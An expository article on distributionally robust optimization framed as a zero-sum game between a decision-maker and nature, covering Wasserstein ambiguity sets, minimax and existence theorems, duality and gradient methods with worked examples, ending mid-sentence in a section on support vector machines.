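# Nash equilibria between a decision-maker and nature in robust learning, and when gradient descent can compute them

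## The game between a decision-maker and nature

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the probability distribution of the data is uncertain. The decision might be a retailer's stock order or the choice of a classifier, and its loss depends on data not yet seen. DRO selects the decision with the smallest expected loss under the worst distribution in a set of plausible ones. The problem is also a zero-sum game between a decision-maker, who picks the decision, and an imagined adversary called nature, who picks the distribution. One player's loss is the other's gain. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Whether an equilibrium exists, and whether a computer can find it, depends on the shape of the loss and on the penalty on nature for changing the data.

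*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. DRO lies between stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programming minimises the expected loss under one distribution, which it assumes the decision-maker knows. In practice that distribution is estimated from a finite sample, and the decision that minimises the loss tends to fit quirks of the sample, which machine learning calls overfitting. Robust optimization drops probabilities and guards against the worst outcome in a set. It can be far too cautious because it treats every outcome in the set alike, however remote. DRO keeps probabilities and minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set.

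Outside computer security, hardly anyone believes that an opponent actually picks the data. Assuming one is still useful because it provides a guarantee. If the true distribution lies in the set, the decision-maker's expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case expected loss over that set. Kuhn and colleagues also point to ambiguity aversion as a justification. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on an urn with an unknown mix. This is evidence of what people prefer, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they ought to prefer it.

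### The players and their choices

Write θ for the decision, Θ for the set of allowed decisions and z for a data point. The loss ℓ(θ, z) is what the decision-maker suffers when the decision is θ and the data point turns out to be z. If a random data point Z follows the distribution Q, the expected loss is the average of ℓ(θ, Z) under Q. Call it L(θ, Q). The DRO problem is then

min over θ of max over Q of L(θ, Q).

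The order matters. The decision-maker commits to θ, and nature replies with the Q that hurts most.

Nature's choice of Q is restricted. It starts from a reference distribution P̂, usually the training data with equal weight on each sample, and every change to P̂ counts against it. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse the game under a very general rule for how much each change counts. The journal version is titled *Nash Equilibria, Regularization, and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

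The rule comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass at the lowest total cost. Kuhn and colleagues picture distributions as piles of sand. Nature reshapes the pile P̂ into the pile Q by moving sand from old places ẑ to new places z. Moving one unit of probability from ẑ to z costs c(z, ẑ), where the function c is called the transport cost. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the sand stays in place (z = ẑ).

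A transport plan records how much sand goes from where to where. Formally it is a joint distribution of a pair (Z, Ẑ) in which Ẑ on its own follows P̂ and Z on its own follows Q. Several plans can produce the same Q, and nature pays for the cheapest:

d(Q, P̂) = min over transport plans of the expected value of c(Z, Ẑ).

Suppose that P̂ puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1, that Q puts half at 1 and half at 2, and that the cost of moving a unit of probability is the squared distance it travels. Nature could leave the half at 1 in place and move the half at 0 to 2, at a cost of ½ × 4 = 2. Moving both halves one step to the right also produces Q and costs ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. This is the lowest possible cost, so d(Q, P̂) = 1.

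The ambiguity set contains every distribution Q with d(Q, P̂) ≤ ε, where ε is nature's budget. Because the budget limits the average cost, nature can shift all of the probability a little or a small part of it a long way. When the cost is the squared distance, many papers use the square root of d, the 2-Wasserstein distance, so a budget of 0.04 corresponds to a Wasserstein radius of 0.2.

One alternative ambiguity set, Scarf's, contains all distributions with a given mean and variance, but very different distributions can share those two numbers. With some statistical divergences, such as Pearson's χ², nature can only reweight the samples already in the data. Transport lets nature create new data points near the existing ones, which is useful for studying classifiers that fail on slightly altered inputs. The modeller can also use the cost function to express prior knowledge. Shafiee and colleagues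 allow asymmetric or nonconvex costs, and an infinite cost forbids a move.

### Two values and a saddle point

When nature moves first, the decision-maker sees Q before choosing θ, and the problem becomes max over Q of min over θ of L(θ, Q). The value of this problem is called the max-min value, and the value when the decision-maker moves first is called the min-max value.

The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, because the decision-maker can do no worse by seeing nature's choice first. For any θ and Q, the smallest loss available against Q is at most L(θ, Q), which is at most the largest loss nature can inflict on θ. Since this holds for every pair, it still holds after maximizing the first quantity over Q and minimizing the last over θ. The difference between the two values is called the duality gap.

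A pair (θ*, Q*) is a Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, when

L(θ*, Q) ≤ L(θ*, Q*) ≤ L(θ, Q*)

for every θ in Θ and every Q in the ambiguity set. By the left inequality nature cannot raise the loss while θ* stays put. By the right one the decision-maker cannot lower it while Q* stays put.

When an equilibrium (θ*, Q*) exists, the min-max and max-min values are equal. The left inequality means that L(θ*, Q*) is the worst loss at θ*, so the min-max value is at most L(θ*, Q*). The right inequality means that L(θ*, Q*) is the lowest loss the decision-maker can achieve against Q*, so the max-min value is at least L(θ*, Q*). The max-min value cannot exceed the min-max value, so both equal L(θ*, Q*). Therefore θ* attains the min-max value, which makes it a robust decision by definition, and Q* attains the max-min value, which makes it a least favourable distribution.

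Conversely, if the min-max and max-min values are equal, some θ* attains the min-max value, and some Q* attains the max-min value, then (θ*, Q*) is an equilibrium. Equal values alone are not enough, because a value can be a limit that no choice attains. For example, with the loss e^(−θ), which does not depend on the data, both values are 0, but no finite θ attains 0. Conditions on continuity and growth exclude such cases.

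### An example to solve by hand

Suppose each data point z is a number, the decision-maker's guess θ can be any real number, and the loss is the squared error (θ − z)². All the training data equal 0, so P̂ puts probability 1 on 0. Nature can move probability from ẑ to any z between −10 and 10, as long as the average of (z − ẑ)² over the whole distribution is at most ε = 0.04.

With all the sand at 0, each Q has only one transport plan, and its cost is the expected value of Z². Write s for that expected value and m for the mean of Z. Nature's budget is then the condition s ≤ 0.04. The variance s − m² is never negative, so m² ≤ s as well. Expanding the square gives

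L(θ, Q) = θ² − 2θm + s,

and nature's whole choice has shrunk to two numbers.

If the decision-maker goes first, nature responds to a given θ by using the full budget, s = 0.04, and moving the mean as far as it can to the other side of zero, to m = −0.2 if θ is positive and m = 0.2 if θ is negative. The worst-case loss is θ² + 0.4|θ| + 0.04 = (|θ| + 0.2)². This is smallest at the robust decision θ* = 0, where the min-max value is 0.04. Averaging the training data would also give θ = 0, so robustness here changes the loss the decision-maker should expect but not the decision.

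Now suppose nature moves first. Against a given Q, the derivative of L in θ is 2θ − 2m, so the best guess is the mean, θ = m. The remaining loss is s − m², the variance of Q. Nature maximizes this variance, and the largest value the budget allows is 0.04, reached only when s = 0.04 and m = 0. The distribution Q*, which puts half its probability at 0.2 and half at −0.2, meets both conditions. The max-min value is therefore also 0.04.

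The pair (0, Q*) satisfies both saddle-point inequalities. If the decision-maker chooses θ = 0, the loss is s, which is at most 0.04 for every allowed Q. If nature chooses Q*, the loss is θ² + 0.04, which is at least 0.04 for every θ.

Nature has other equilibrium strategies. It could leave 0.9996 of the probability at 0 and move 0.0002 to each of 10 and −10. The mean is still 0 and the cost is 0.0004 × 100 = 0.04. For every decision, the expected squared loss is the same under this distribution as under Q*, although Q* describes many small errors and this distribution describes a few very large ones.

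The limits at ±10 do not affect the answer, but they matter for the general existence theorem of Shafiee and colleagues, which requires the loss to grow more slowly in z than the transport cost. With a squared loss and a squared cost, this condition holds on a bounded interval but not on the whole real line.

### Worst-case and least favourable distributions

Suppose instead that nature moves all the probability to 0.2. The cost is 0.2² = 0.04, exactly the budget, and the loss at θ = 0 is also 0.04, the largest nature can achieve. This distribution is therefore a best response to the robust decision, but it is not a Nash strategy. A decision-maker who knew of it would move to θ = 0.2 and reduce the loss to zero, which violates the right-hand inequality.

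The table compares four distributions that each use the whole budget. All four are best responses to θ = 0, and they differ only in what happens once the decision-maker can respond.

| Nature's distribution | Mean | Loss at θ = 0 | Loss after the decision-maker's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.2, half at −0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9996 at 0, 0.0002 at each of ±10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
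| Three quarters at 0.2, one quarter at −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| All at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |

A worst-case distribution maximises L(θ, Q) for one fixed θ. A least favourable distribution maximises the loss that remains after the decision-maker's best reply. At an equilibrium, nature's strategy has both properties. Shafiee and colleagues stress that every Nash strategy of nature is a best response to a Nash strategy of the decision-maker, but such a best response need not be a Nash strategy.

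Alternating best responses does not solve the problem. If nature puts everything at 0.2, the decision-maker moves to 0.2. Nature's best response is then to put everything at −0.2, for a loss of 0.16. The decision-maker follows to −0.2, nature returns to 0.2, and the cycle repeats forever.

The two kinds of distribution also differ in how hard they are to compute. A worst-case distribution maximises the expected loss for a fixed θ, which is linear in Q. In the example with θ = 0, this loss is s. A least favourable distribution maximises the loss after the decision-maker's best reply, which is a minimum over many such linear functions and is therefore concave in Q. In the example, it is s − m². Shafiee and colleagues describe the concave problem as considerably more challenging, but its solution has practical appeal. In machine learning, a worst-case distribution for one trained model supplies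 adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make that model err. A least favourable distribution is not tailored to any particular model, and in Shafiee and colleagues' image experiments it produced pictures that can deceive people as well as algorithms.

### Why nature has to spread its probability

Suppose nature had to put all its probability on a single point z. The budget then confines z to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If nature goes first, the decision-maker sets θ = z, so the loss is always 0 and so is the max-min value. If the decision-maker goes first, nature picks the end of the range farther from θ. The loss is then (|θ| + 0.2)², as before, and the min-max value stays at 0.04. Because the two values differ, no pair (θ, z) is an equilibrium.

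Splitting the probability between 0.2 and −0.2 closes the gap. One can read Q* as a mixed strategy, a random choice among a player's options with fixed probabilities. Nature tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two points, and the decision-maker cannot copy nature's choice because it must act before the toss.

The geometric property behind this is convexity, which means that a set contains every mixture of its members. The ambiguity set is convex, but the set of single points is not, since a half-and-half mixture of two different points is not a single point. If Q₁ and Q₂ both respect the budget, nature can reach any mixture of them by mixing their transport plans in the same proportions. The transport cost of the mixed plan is an average of two costs that are each at most ε, so it is also at most ε.

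### A price in place of a budget

With real data, nature's problem looks hard to solve even for a fixed θ. There are infinitely many candidates for Q, and Shafiee and colleagues note that checking whether a given Q is within the budget is #P-hard, even when P̂ is supported on finitely many points. This rules out an efficient general method unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

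The way round the obstacle is to replace the budget by a price. Let nature spend as much as it likes, but charge it λ for each unit of transport cost. It can then deal with every data point separately. From the point ẑ it moves to whichever z offers the most loss net of the charge, and the amount it achieves is the c-transform of the loss:

ℓ_c(θ, λ, ẑ) = max over z of { ℓ(θ, z) − λ c(z, ẑ) }.

The duality formula connects the price to the budget. For ε > 0,

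max over Q of L(θ, Q) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + average of ℓ_c(θ, λ, Ẑ) under P̂ }.

The search over distributions within the budget on the left side becomes a search over a single number λ on the right, and the function in braces is convex in λ.

The upper-bound half of the formula has a short proof. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0 and any distribution Q that nature may choose, the minimum-cost transport plan to Q has average cost at most ε. Adding λε to L(θ, Q) and subtracting λ times that average cost therefore cannot lower it, so L(θ, Q) is at most λε plus the average of ℓ(θ, Z) − λc(Z, Ẑ) under the plan. By definition, ℓ(θ, Z) − λc(Z, Ẑ) never exceeds ℓ_c(θ, λ, Ẑ), so the right side of the formula is an upper bound for every λ ≥ 0.

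Some multiplier λ makes the bound exact. Let V(u) be the worst-case loss when the budget is u. Mixing a distribution that uses u₁ of the budget with one that uses u₂ gives the average of their losses and uses at most the average of u₁ and u₂, so V is concave. At any point inside its range, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it there and never falls below it. Let λ be the slope of that line at u = ε. With this λ, nature gains nothing by using more or less than ε, and the bound holds with equality. We need ε > 0 because the curve can rise vertically at u = 0, and then no such line exists.

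Kuhn and colleagues prove the formula along these lines, using an argument they credit to Zhang, Yang and Gao. Their proof covers losses that are upper semicontinuous in z (at a jump, the loss takes the higher value) and whose expected value under P̂ is greater than minus infinity. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, as well as Zhao and Guan, had proved the formula in 2018 for reference distributions on finitely many points and a cost equal to the distance. Blanchet and Murthy, and then Gao and Kleywegt, extended the result to general costs and reference distributions.

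The example provides a check. At θ = 0, with all the data at 0, the c-transform is the maximum of z² − λz² = (1 − λ)z² over z between −10 and 10. If λ is below 1, nature chooses either end of the interval, and the maximum is 100(1 − λ). If λ is 1 or more, the maximum is 0. The function to minimise is therefore 0.04λ + 100(1 − λ) up to λ = 1 and 0.04λ from there on. It falls steeply until λ = 1 and then rises slowly, so its minimum is 0.04, as expected.

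The case θ = 0.2 is a less symmetric test. When λ ≥ 1.02, the limits at ±10 have no effect, nature's best point is z = −0.2/(λ − 1), and the c-transform equals 0.04λ/(λ − 1). The sum 0.04λ + 0.04λ/(λ − 1) is smallest at λ = 2, where it equals 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. This matches the direct calculation, which gave (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16. At λ = 2 nature moves to z = −0.2, which also agrees with the direct calculation.

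The best λ is also the rate at which extra budget raises the worst-case loss. One more unit of budget raises it by about one unit at θ = 0 and about two at θ = 0.2. However, λ does not always identify nature's strategy. At θ = 0 and λ = 1, the expression (1 − λ)z² is zero for every z, so nature is indifferent among all points in the interval. The formula gives the worst-case loss of 0.04 but does not show that nature should balance its probability around zero. Finding a least favourable distribution requires solving the max-min problem as well.

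### What gradient descent can guarantee

Minimising over θ and λ together turns the DRO problem into an ordinary minimisation:

min over θ and λ ≥ 0 of { λε + average of ℓ_c(θ, λ, Ẑ) under P̂ }.

Gradient descent is a natural way to minimize an objective. It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the objective falls fastest. Its guarantees depend on whether the objective is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Any point where all the derivatives of a convex function are zero is a global minimum. On a smooth convex function that has a minimum, gradient descent with suitably small steps approaches the minimum value from any starting point.

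The objective above is convex when Θ is a convex set and the loss is convex in θ, because each expression ℓ(θ, z) − λc(z, ẑ) is then jointly convex in θ and λ, and maxima and averages preserve convexity. The maximisation over z inside the c-transform must also be solvable, which is easier when the expression has a single peak in z. In the example, the loss (θ − z)² is convex in z, but once λ exceeds 1, the curvature of λc(z, ẑ) outweighs that of the loss, so their difference is concave and has a single peak.

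When the loss is not convex in θ, as in a neural network, the derivatives can be zero at points that are not minima. The usual guarantee is then convergence to some point where the derivatives are zero, called a stationary point, but it does not cover how good that point is. Kuhn and colleagues report this kind of guarantee for a related family of problems, in which a risk measure replaces the expected loss and the dual reformulation can be nonconvex.

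Gradient descent–ascent (GDA) works on the game directly, stepping the decision downhill and nature's choice uphill on the same objective. Even in the tiny example, a stationary point may not be an equilibrium. Suppose nature again chooses a single point and GDA starts at θ = 0 and z = 0. The derivatives of (θ − z)² in θ and in z are both zero, so neither player moves and the loss stays at 0. But z = 0 minimizes the loss over nature's choices, and nature could raise the loss to 0.04 by moving to 0.2 or −0.2.

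Shafiee and colleagues identify practically relevant classes of problems that efficient gradient descent algorithms can handle even if the loss or the transport cost (but not both) is nonconvex.

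## When an equilibrium exists

In the squared-error example, an equilibrium appeared once nature could split its probability between two points. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomising always produces an equilibrium when both players in a zero-sum game have finitely many options. The min-max and max-min values are then equal, and each player has a mixed strategy that attains them. Maurice Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 extends this equality to infinite sets of options, provided both sets are convex and at least one is compact. In its simplest form, the theorem also requires the objective to be convex and lower semicontinuous in the minimiser's choice, and concave and upper semicontinuous in the maximiser's.

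A lower semicontinuous function takes the lower value at a jump. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. For sets of ordinary vectors, this is the same as being closed and bounded.

In a DRO game the expected loss L(θ, Q) is linear in Q, and therefore concave. Compactness is harder to establish, because nature chooses from an infinite-dimensional set of distributions (the ambiguity set), and many popular ambiguity sets are not compact. Kuhn and colleagues complain that many studies of worst-case risk invoke Sion's theorem without noticing that the theorem requires a compact ambiguity set and an expected loss that is upper semicontinuous in Q.

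### The minimax theorem for transport costs

Shafiee and colleagues prove a minimax theorem for ambiguity sets built from a transport cost. They assume throughout that Θ is convex and that the loss ℓ(θ, z) is convex in θ for every z. A first group of further conditions on the decision-maker's side makes the two values equal and guarantees that a robust decision exists. A second group, on nature's side, is also sufficient on its own to make the values equal, and it guarantees that a least favourable distribution exists. If both groups hold, the game has a Nash equilibrium.

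| Side | Condition | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Θ is convex, and the loss is convex in θ | The average of several decisions does at least as well as a random choice among them |
| Decision-maker | The loss is lower semicontinuous in θ, and its negative part has no heavy tails (automatic if the loss is never negative) | The expected loss is lower semicontinuous in θ |
| Decision-maker | For one allowed Q, the decisions with L(θ, Q) ≤ a form a compact set, whatever the number a | Good decisions cannot run off to infinity |
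| Decision-maker | Some decision has a finite worst-case loss | The min-max value is not +∞ |
| Nature | The transport cost is lower semicontinuous and at least the p-th power of a distance whose closed balls are compact; moving all the data to some fixed point has a finite average cost | The ambiguity set is compact |
| Nature | The loss is upper semicontinuous in z, has a finite average under P̂, and grows more slowly than that p-th power | The expected loss is upper semicontinuous in Q |
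| Nature | Against some allowed Q, no sequence of decisions drives the loss to −∞ | The max-min value is not −∞ |

The conditions on the decision-maker's side rule out two ways a minimum can fail to exist. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is θ except at θ = 0, where it jumps up to 1. This loss is convex, but no decision attains its infimum, 0. Lower semicontinuity rules out such a jump. The compactness condition rules out losses like e^(−θ) from the previous section, which approaches its infimum only as θ tends to infinity. In practice one usually checks the compactness condition at Q = P̂, where it holds if Θ is closed and bounded or if the average training loss tends to infinity as θ does.

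These conditions carry over from a single Q to the worst case. The worst-case loss is a maximum of lower semicontinuous functions of θ, so it is lower semicontinuous. It is at least as large as L(θ, Q) for the Q that satisfies the compactness condition. The decisions whose worst-case loss is at most a therefore form a closed subset of a compact set, so the worst-case loss attains its minimum.

### Why the two values agree

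Shafiee and colleagues derive the equality from two "lopsided" minimax theorems in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues, which need compactness on only one side. When the ambiguity set is compact and the expected loss is finite, a more elementary argument works and makes the role of each condition clearer.

Let v be the max-min value and let a be any number larger than v. For every allowed Q, some decision has an expected loss below a. Because the expected loss is upper semicontinuous in Q, the same decision keeps the loss below a in an open neighborhood of Q. These neighborhoods cover the ambiguity set, which is compact, so finitely many of them cover it. The corresponding decisions form a finite menu θ₁, …, θₖ such that, for every allowed Q, at least one decision on the menu has an expected loss below a.

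Now represent each Q by the list of its k losses, L(θ₁, Q), …, L(θₖ, Q), as a point in k-dimensional space. These points form a convex set, because the ambiguity set is convex and the losses are linear in Q. None of the points has all its coordinates at or above a. A flat surface therefore separates the set from the region where every coordinate is at least a, and the direction of that surface supplies weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and summing to 1, such that

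w₁L(θ₁, Q) + … + wₖL(θₖ, Q) ≤ a for every allowed Q.

A decision-maker who draws θᵢ with probability wᵢ therefore has an expected loss of at most a, whatever nature does. Up to this point, the argument is essentially von Neumann's theorem for a player with finitely many choices. The average decision w₁θ₁ + … + wₖθₖ lies in Θ, and because the loss is convex in θ, its loss is at most the same weighted average of the individual losses. This single decision therefore also guarantees a loss of at most a, so the min-max value is at most a. Since a can be arbitrarily close to v, the min-max value is at most v. It is never smaller than v, so the two are equal.

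In the squared-error example, tossing a coin between θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1 limits the expected loss to 0.05. Choosing their average, 0, limits it to 0.04.

The argument also works with the players' roles swapped. Suppose good decisions form a compact set. Then for any number below the min-max value, there are finitely many distributions such that every decision has a loss above that number under at least one of them. Nature can mix these distributions, and the mixture is itself an allowed distribution. This version does not require a compact ambiguity set or a limit on how fast the loss grows in z.

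### Why the ambiguity set is compact

Closeness between distributions is defined here by weak convergence. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to Q if the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges to its expected value under Q. By Prokhorov's theorem, a set of distributions is compact in this sense exactly when it is closed and tight. A set is tight if, for every ε > 0, a single bounded region contains at least 1 − ε of the probability under every distribution in the set.

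Transport budgets make the ambiguity set tight because the cost of moving probability grows with distance. With all the data at 0, a squared-distance cost and a budget of 0.04, the expected value of Z² is at most 0.04. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that |Z| exceeds R by 0.04/R², so at most 1% of the probability lies farther than 2 from the origin, whichever distribution nature picks. The set is also closed. The transport cost of a weak limit cannot exceed the limit of the costs, so a sequence of distributions within the budget cannot converge to one outside it.

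The second property can easily fail. Kuhn and colleagues show that it fails for Scarf's ambiguity set, which fixes the mean and the variance. Suppose the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. A distribution that puts probability 1/(2i²) on each of i and −i, and the rest on 0, is in the set for every positive integer i. As i grows, these distributions converge weakly to the one that puts all its probability on 0, which is outside the set because its variance is 0. If the modeller only requires the expected value of Z² to be at most 1, the limit satisfies the constraint and the set is compact.

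Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020), in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*, give a short proof that the ambiguity set is compact when the cost is the p-th power of a distance d whose closed balls are compact and the reference distribution has a finite p-th moment. They also show that all such ambiguity sets are compact only if the closed balls are. Shafiee and colleagues extend the result to general costs c that satisfy c(z, ẑ) ≥ d(z, ẑ)^p. Any distribution within budget under c is then also within budget under d^p, so the ambiguity set for c is contained in a compact set. It is also closed, because c is lower semicontinuous, and is therefore compact.

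### How fast the loss may grow

Nature has an optimal strategy if the ambiguity set is compact and the expected loss is upper semicontinuous in Q. Compactness alone is not enough, because the expected loss could approach its supremum along a sequence of distributions and then drop at the limit. If the loss is upper semicontinuous in z and bounded above, the expected loss is upper semicontinuous on any ambiguity set. But many ordinary losses are unbounded above, including, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, every nonconstant convex loss on the whole space.

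A transport budget allows some unbounded losses, provided they grow more slowly than the cost. Suppose the loss at z is at most g(1 + d(z, z₀)^r) for a fixed point z₀, a constant g and an exponent r < p. The budget keeps the average of d(Z, z₀)^p below one constant C for every allowed Q. Now cut the loss off at g(1 + R^r), the highest value it could reach within distance R of z₀. At a point farther away, the cut removes at most g·d(z, z₀)^r, which is at most g·d(z, z₀)^p / R^(p−r). The cut therefore changes the expected loss by at most

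gC / R^(p−r),

and this bound applies to all allowed distributions at once. It shrinks to zero as R grows. The truncated loss is bounded above, so its expectation is upper semicontinuous, and the error is too small to destroy that property in the limit. If r equals p, the bound is gC for every R, and the argument fails.

Yue and colleagues also show that, when the cost is the p-th power of a distance, the worst-case loss is finite exactly when the loss grows no faster than the cost. As an example of faster growth, suppose all the data are at 0, the cost of moving probability from 0 to z is |z|, and the loss is z². Nature can move a fraction ε/n of the probability to n. The total cost is ε for every n, but the expected loss is εn, which has no upper limit. When the loss grows more slowly than the cost, some distribution attains the worst case. When the two grow at the same rate, the worst-case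 loss is finite, but there may be no distribution that attains it.

### Equal values without an equilibrium

In the borderline case, the two values can be equal while nature has no strategy that attains them. Let θ and z be any real numbers, let all the data equal 0, let the transport cost be |z|, and let the loss be

ℓ(θ, z) = θ² + max(0, |z| − 1).

The loss is convex in θ, and θ = 0 is the best decision against every distribution. With a budget ε > 0, nature can choose any Q under which the expected value of |Z| is at most ε. Its objective is to maximize the expected value of max(0, |Z| − 1).

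Nature earns nothing for the first unit of distance and one unit of loss for every further unit, so it does best to move a little probability very far. If it puts ε/n at the point n and leaves the rest at 0, the cost is exactly ε and the expected loss at θ = 0 is

(ε/n)(n − 1) = ε − ε/n.

The loss approaches ε as n grows. It cannot exceed ε, because max(0, |z| − 1) is at most |z|. It cannot equal ε either, because the two expressions are equal only at z = 0, so nature would have to leave all the probability there, and the loss would then be 0. The min-max and max-min values are both ε, and θ = 0 is a robust decision, but no least favourable distribution exists, so there is no equilibrium.

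Nature's strategies converge weakly to the distribution with all its mass at 0. The expected loss under this limit is 0, while the losses along the sequence approach ε. The expected loss is not upper semicontinuous, because all of the loss comes from probability that shrinks to 0 as it moves out to infinity. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives a similar example, in which two-point distributions approach the worst-case loss while one of the points goes to infinity. The paper also proves that a worst-case distribution exists in its setting if the data space is compact or the loss is concave in z.

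The duality formula gives the right value here but does not show the problem. At θ = 0 the c-transform is infinite for λ < 1 and zero for λ ≥ 1, so the optimal multiplier is λ = 1 and the formula gives ε. At λ = 1, however, nature's only best move from the data point is to stay at 0, which produces no loss.

Two small changes restore the equilibrium:

- If z must lie between −M and M, for some M larger than both 1 and ε, nature does best to put ε/M at M. The expected loss is ε(1 − 1/M), and nature attains it.
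- If the cost is z² instead of |z| and ε is at most 4, nature does best to put ε/4 at z = 2. The expected loss is ε/4. Nature cannot do better, because |z| − 1 is never more than z²/4.

For some purposes the missing equilibrium hardly matters. If the decision-maker chooses θ = 0 and nature places probability ε/n at n, the decision-maker cannot gain by deviating and nature can gain at most ε/n. The players can therefore get as close to an equilibrium as they like by increasing n. The robust decision and its guarantee are unaffected, but there is no equilibrium distribution to sample from or inspect.

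In other games the decision-maker loses something too. When a least favourable distribution Q* exists, Shafiee and colleagues note, the robust decision minimises the ordinary expected loss under Q*. It is then the right decision for at least one distribution that nature might choose. Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, construct a game in which this fails. Their loss is

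f(θ) + (z² − log(z² + 1)) f(θ − 4),

where f is the absolute value with its corner at zero rounded off. There is one data point, at 0, the cost is the squared distance and the budget is 1.

The first term pulls θ towards 0 and the second pulls it towards 4. Nature controls only the average weight on the second term. It can bring this weight as close to 1 as it likes by moving a little probability very far away, but the logarithm keeps the weight below 1. At a weight of 1, the two pulls would balance and every θ from 1 to 3 would give a total loss of 4. These are the robust decisions, and 4 is both the min-max and the max-min value. At any weight below 1, the pull towards 0 is stronger and the best decision is less than 1 (about 0.73 at a weight of 0.9). No robust decision is optimal against any distribution nature can choose, so the game has no equilibrium.

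### What need not be convex

The theorem requires the loss to be convex in θ but does not require it to be concave in z, even though nature maximises the loss. Concavity is unnecessary because nature chooses a distribution over data points, which is already a mixed strategy, so it can put probability on two points without putting any on the points between them. The decision-maker must choose a single θ, and convexity ensures that the average of several decisions is at least as good as choosing among them at random. If the loss is not convex in θ, an equilibrium may require the decision-maker to randomise too, as happens with classifiers judged by their error rate.

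Without convexity in θ, a weaker solution called a Stackelberg equilibrium can still exist. The decision-maker commits to θ first, and nature gives its best response. The decision-maker may then want to change θ, which a Nash equilibrium rules out. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves, for a related ambiguity set, that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when Θ is compact and the loss satisfies continuity and growth conditions. With the added assumptions that Θ is convex and the loss is convex in θ, the paper uses Sion's theorem to show that the order of play does not affect the value.

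The transport cost does not have to be convex either, because the ambiguity set is convex even when the cost is not. Shafiee and colleagues give the example of the discrete metric, which assigns a cost of 1 to any move, regardless of distance. A budget of ε then lets nature move up to a fraction ε of the probability anywhere.

In the squared-error game with all the data at 0, z between −1 and 1, and a budget of 0.04, the discrete metric lets nature move 2% of the probability to 1 and another 2% to −1. The mean stays at 0 and the variance becomes 0.04. No allowed distribution produces a loss above 0.04 when the decision-maker chooses θ = 0, and no decision produces a loss below 0.04 against this distribution, so the pair is an equilibrium even though the transport cost is nonconvex.

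With this cost, the data space must be compact. On a closed interval of length D, the cost of 1 is at least (|z − ẑ|/D)^p, as the theorem requires. On the whole real line, nature could move 4% of the probability arbitrarily far at the same cost, so the ambiguity set would not be tight.

Costs can also depend on direction. The local Mahalanobis cost, which Shafiee and colleagues take from Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, is a squared distance whose scale depends on the starting point:

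c(z, ẑ) = (z − ẑ)ᵀ A(ẑ) (z − ẑ),

where A(ẑ) is a positive definite matrix. In one dimension, if A(0) = 1 and A(1) = 4, a move from 0 to 1 costs 1 and the return trip costs 4. A modeller could use such a cost to make reliable measurements more expensive to alter than noisy ones. The conditions on the cost hold if A varies continuously, the reference distribution has finite second moments, and the smallest eigenvalue of A(ẑ) stays above some positive number. Otherwise, nature might find places from which long moves cost almost nothing.

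An earlier minimax theorem, also by Blanchet, Murthy and Si, covers only squared-norm costs and reference distributions that put equal weight on each sample. It requires a continuous, nonnegative loss that is convex in θ, and an expected loss under the true distribution that has a unique minimiser in the interior of Θ. This last assumption is hard to check because the true distribution is unknown. Shafiee and colleagues replace it with the compactness condition, which one can check on the training data. They also allow general costs, losses of either sign and reference distributions that are not discrete. The older theorem proves that the two values are equal but not that nature attains them. It could not prove attainment in general, because Blanchet, Murthy and Si give an example with equal values and no equilibrium.

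### Sufficient but not necessary

A game that violates the conditions can still have an equilibrium. In the squared-error example, the growth condition fails if z can be any real number, but θ = 0 and the even split between 0.2 and −0.2 still form an equilibrium.

This game differs from the escaping-mass example in how much loss nature can cause per unit of transport cost. At θ = 0, squared error gives one unit of loss per unit of cost at any distance, so nature gains nothing by moving mass farther. With the loss max(0, |z| − 1), the ratio is 1 − 1/|z| beyond |z| = 1, which rises toward 1 with distance but never reaches it. A condition based only on growth rates cannot distinguish these cases. For the support vector machine, a linear classifier, the loss and transport cost can both grow linearly over an unbounded space, yet Shafiee and colleagues find a continuum of equilibria, which finite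 convex programs can compute.

Sharper conditions exist, but they are harder to use. Yue and colleagues mention Gao and Kleywegt's necessary and sufficient condition for a worst-case distribution to exist. Checking it requires first solving the dual problem for the optimal dual variable λ. For one family of Wasserstein estimation problems, *Exactly or Approximately Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation* (2025) shows that an equilibrium exists if and only if a related finite-dimensional game has one. The paper gives a counterexample with no equilibrium, a necessary and sufficient condition for one to exist, and a sufficient condition that is easier to check.

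## A support vector machine: computing both sides' strategies exactly

The existence theorem guarantees an equilibrium without showing how to find one. Shafiee and colleagues show that both players' problems reduce to convex programs with finitely many variables if there are finitely many data points and the loss has a suitable shape, as the support vector machine's loss does.

Suppose the reference distribution puts probability pⱼ on the data point ẑⱼ, for j from 1 to J. The loss must be the largest of finitely many pieces,

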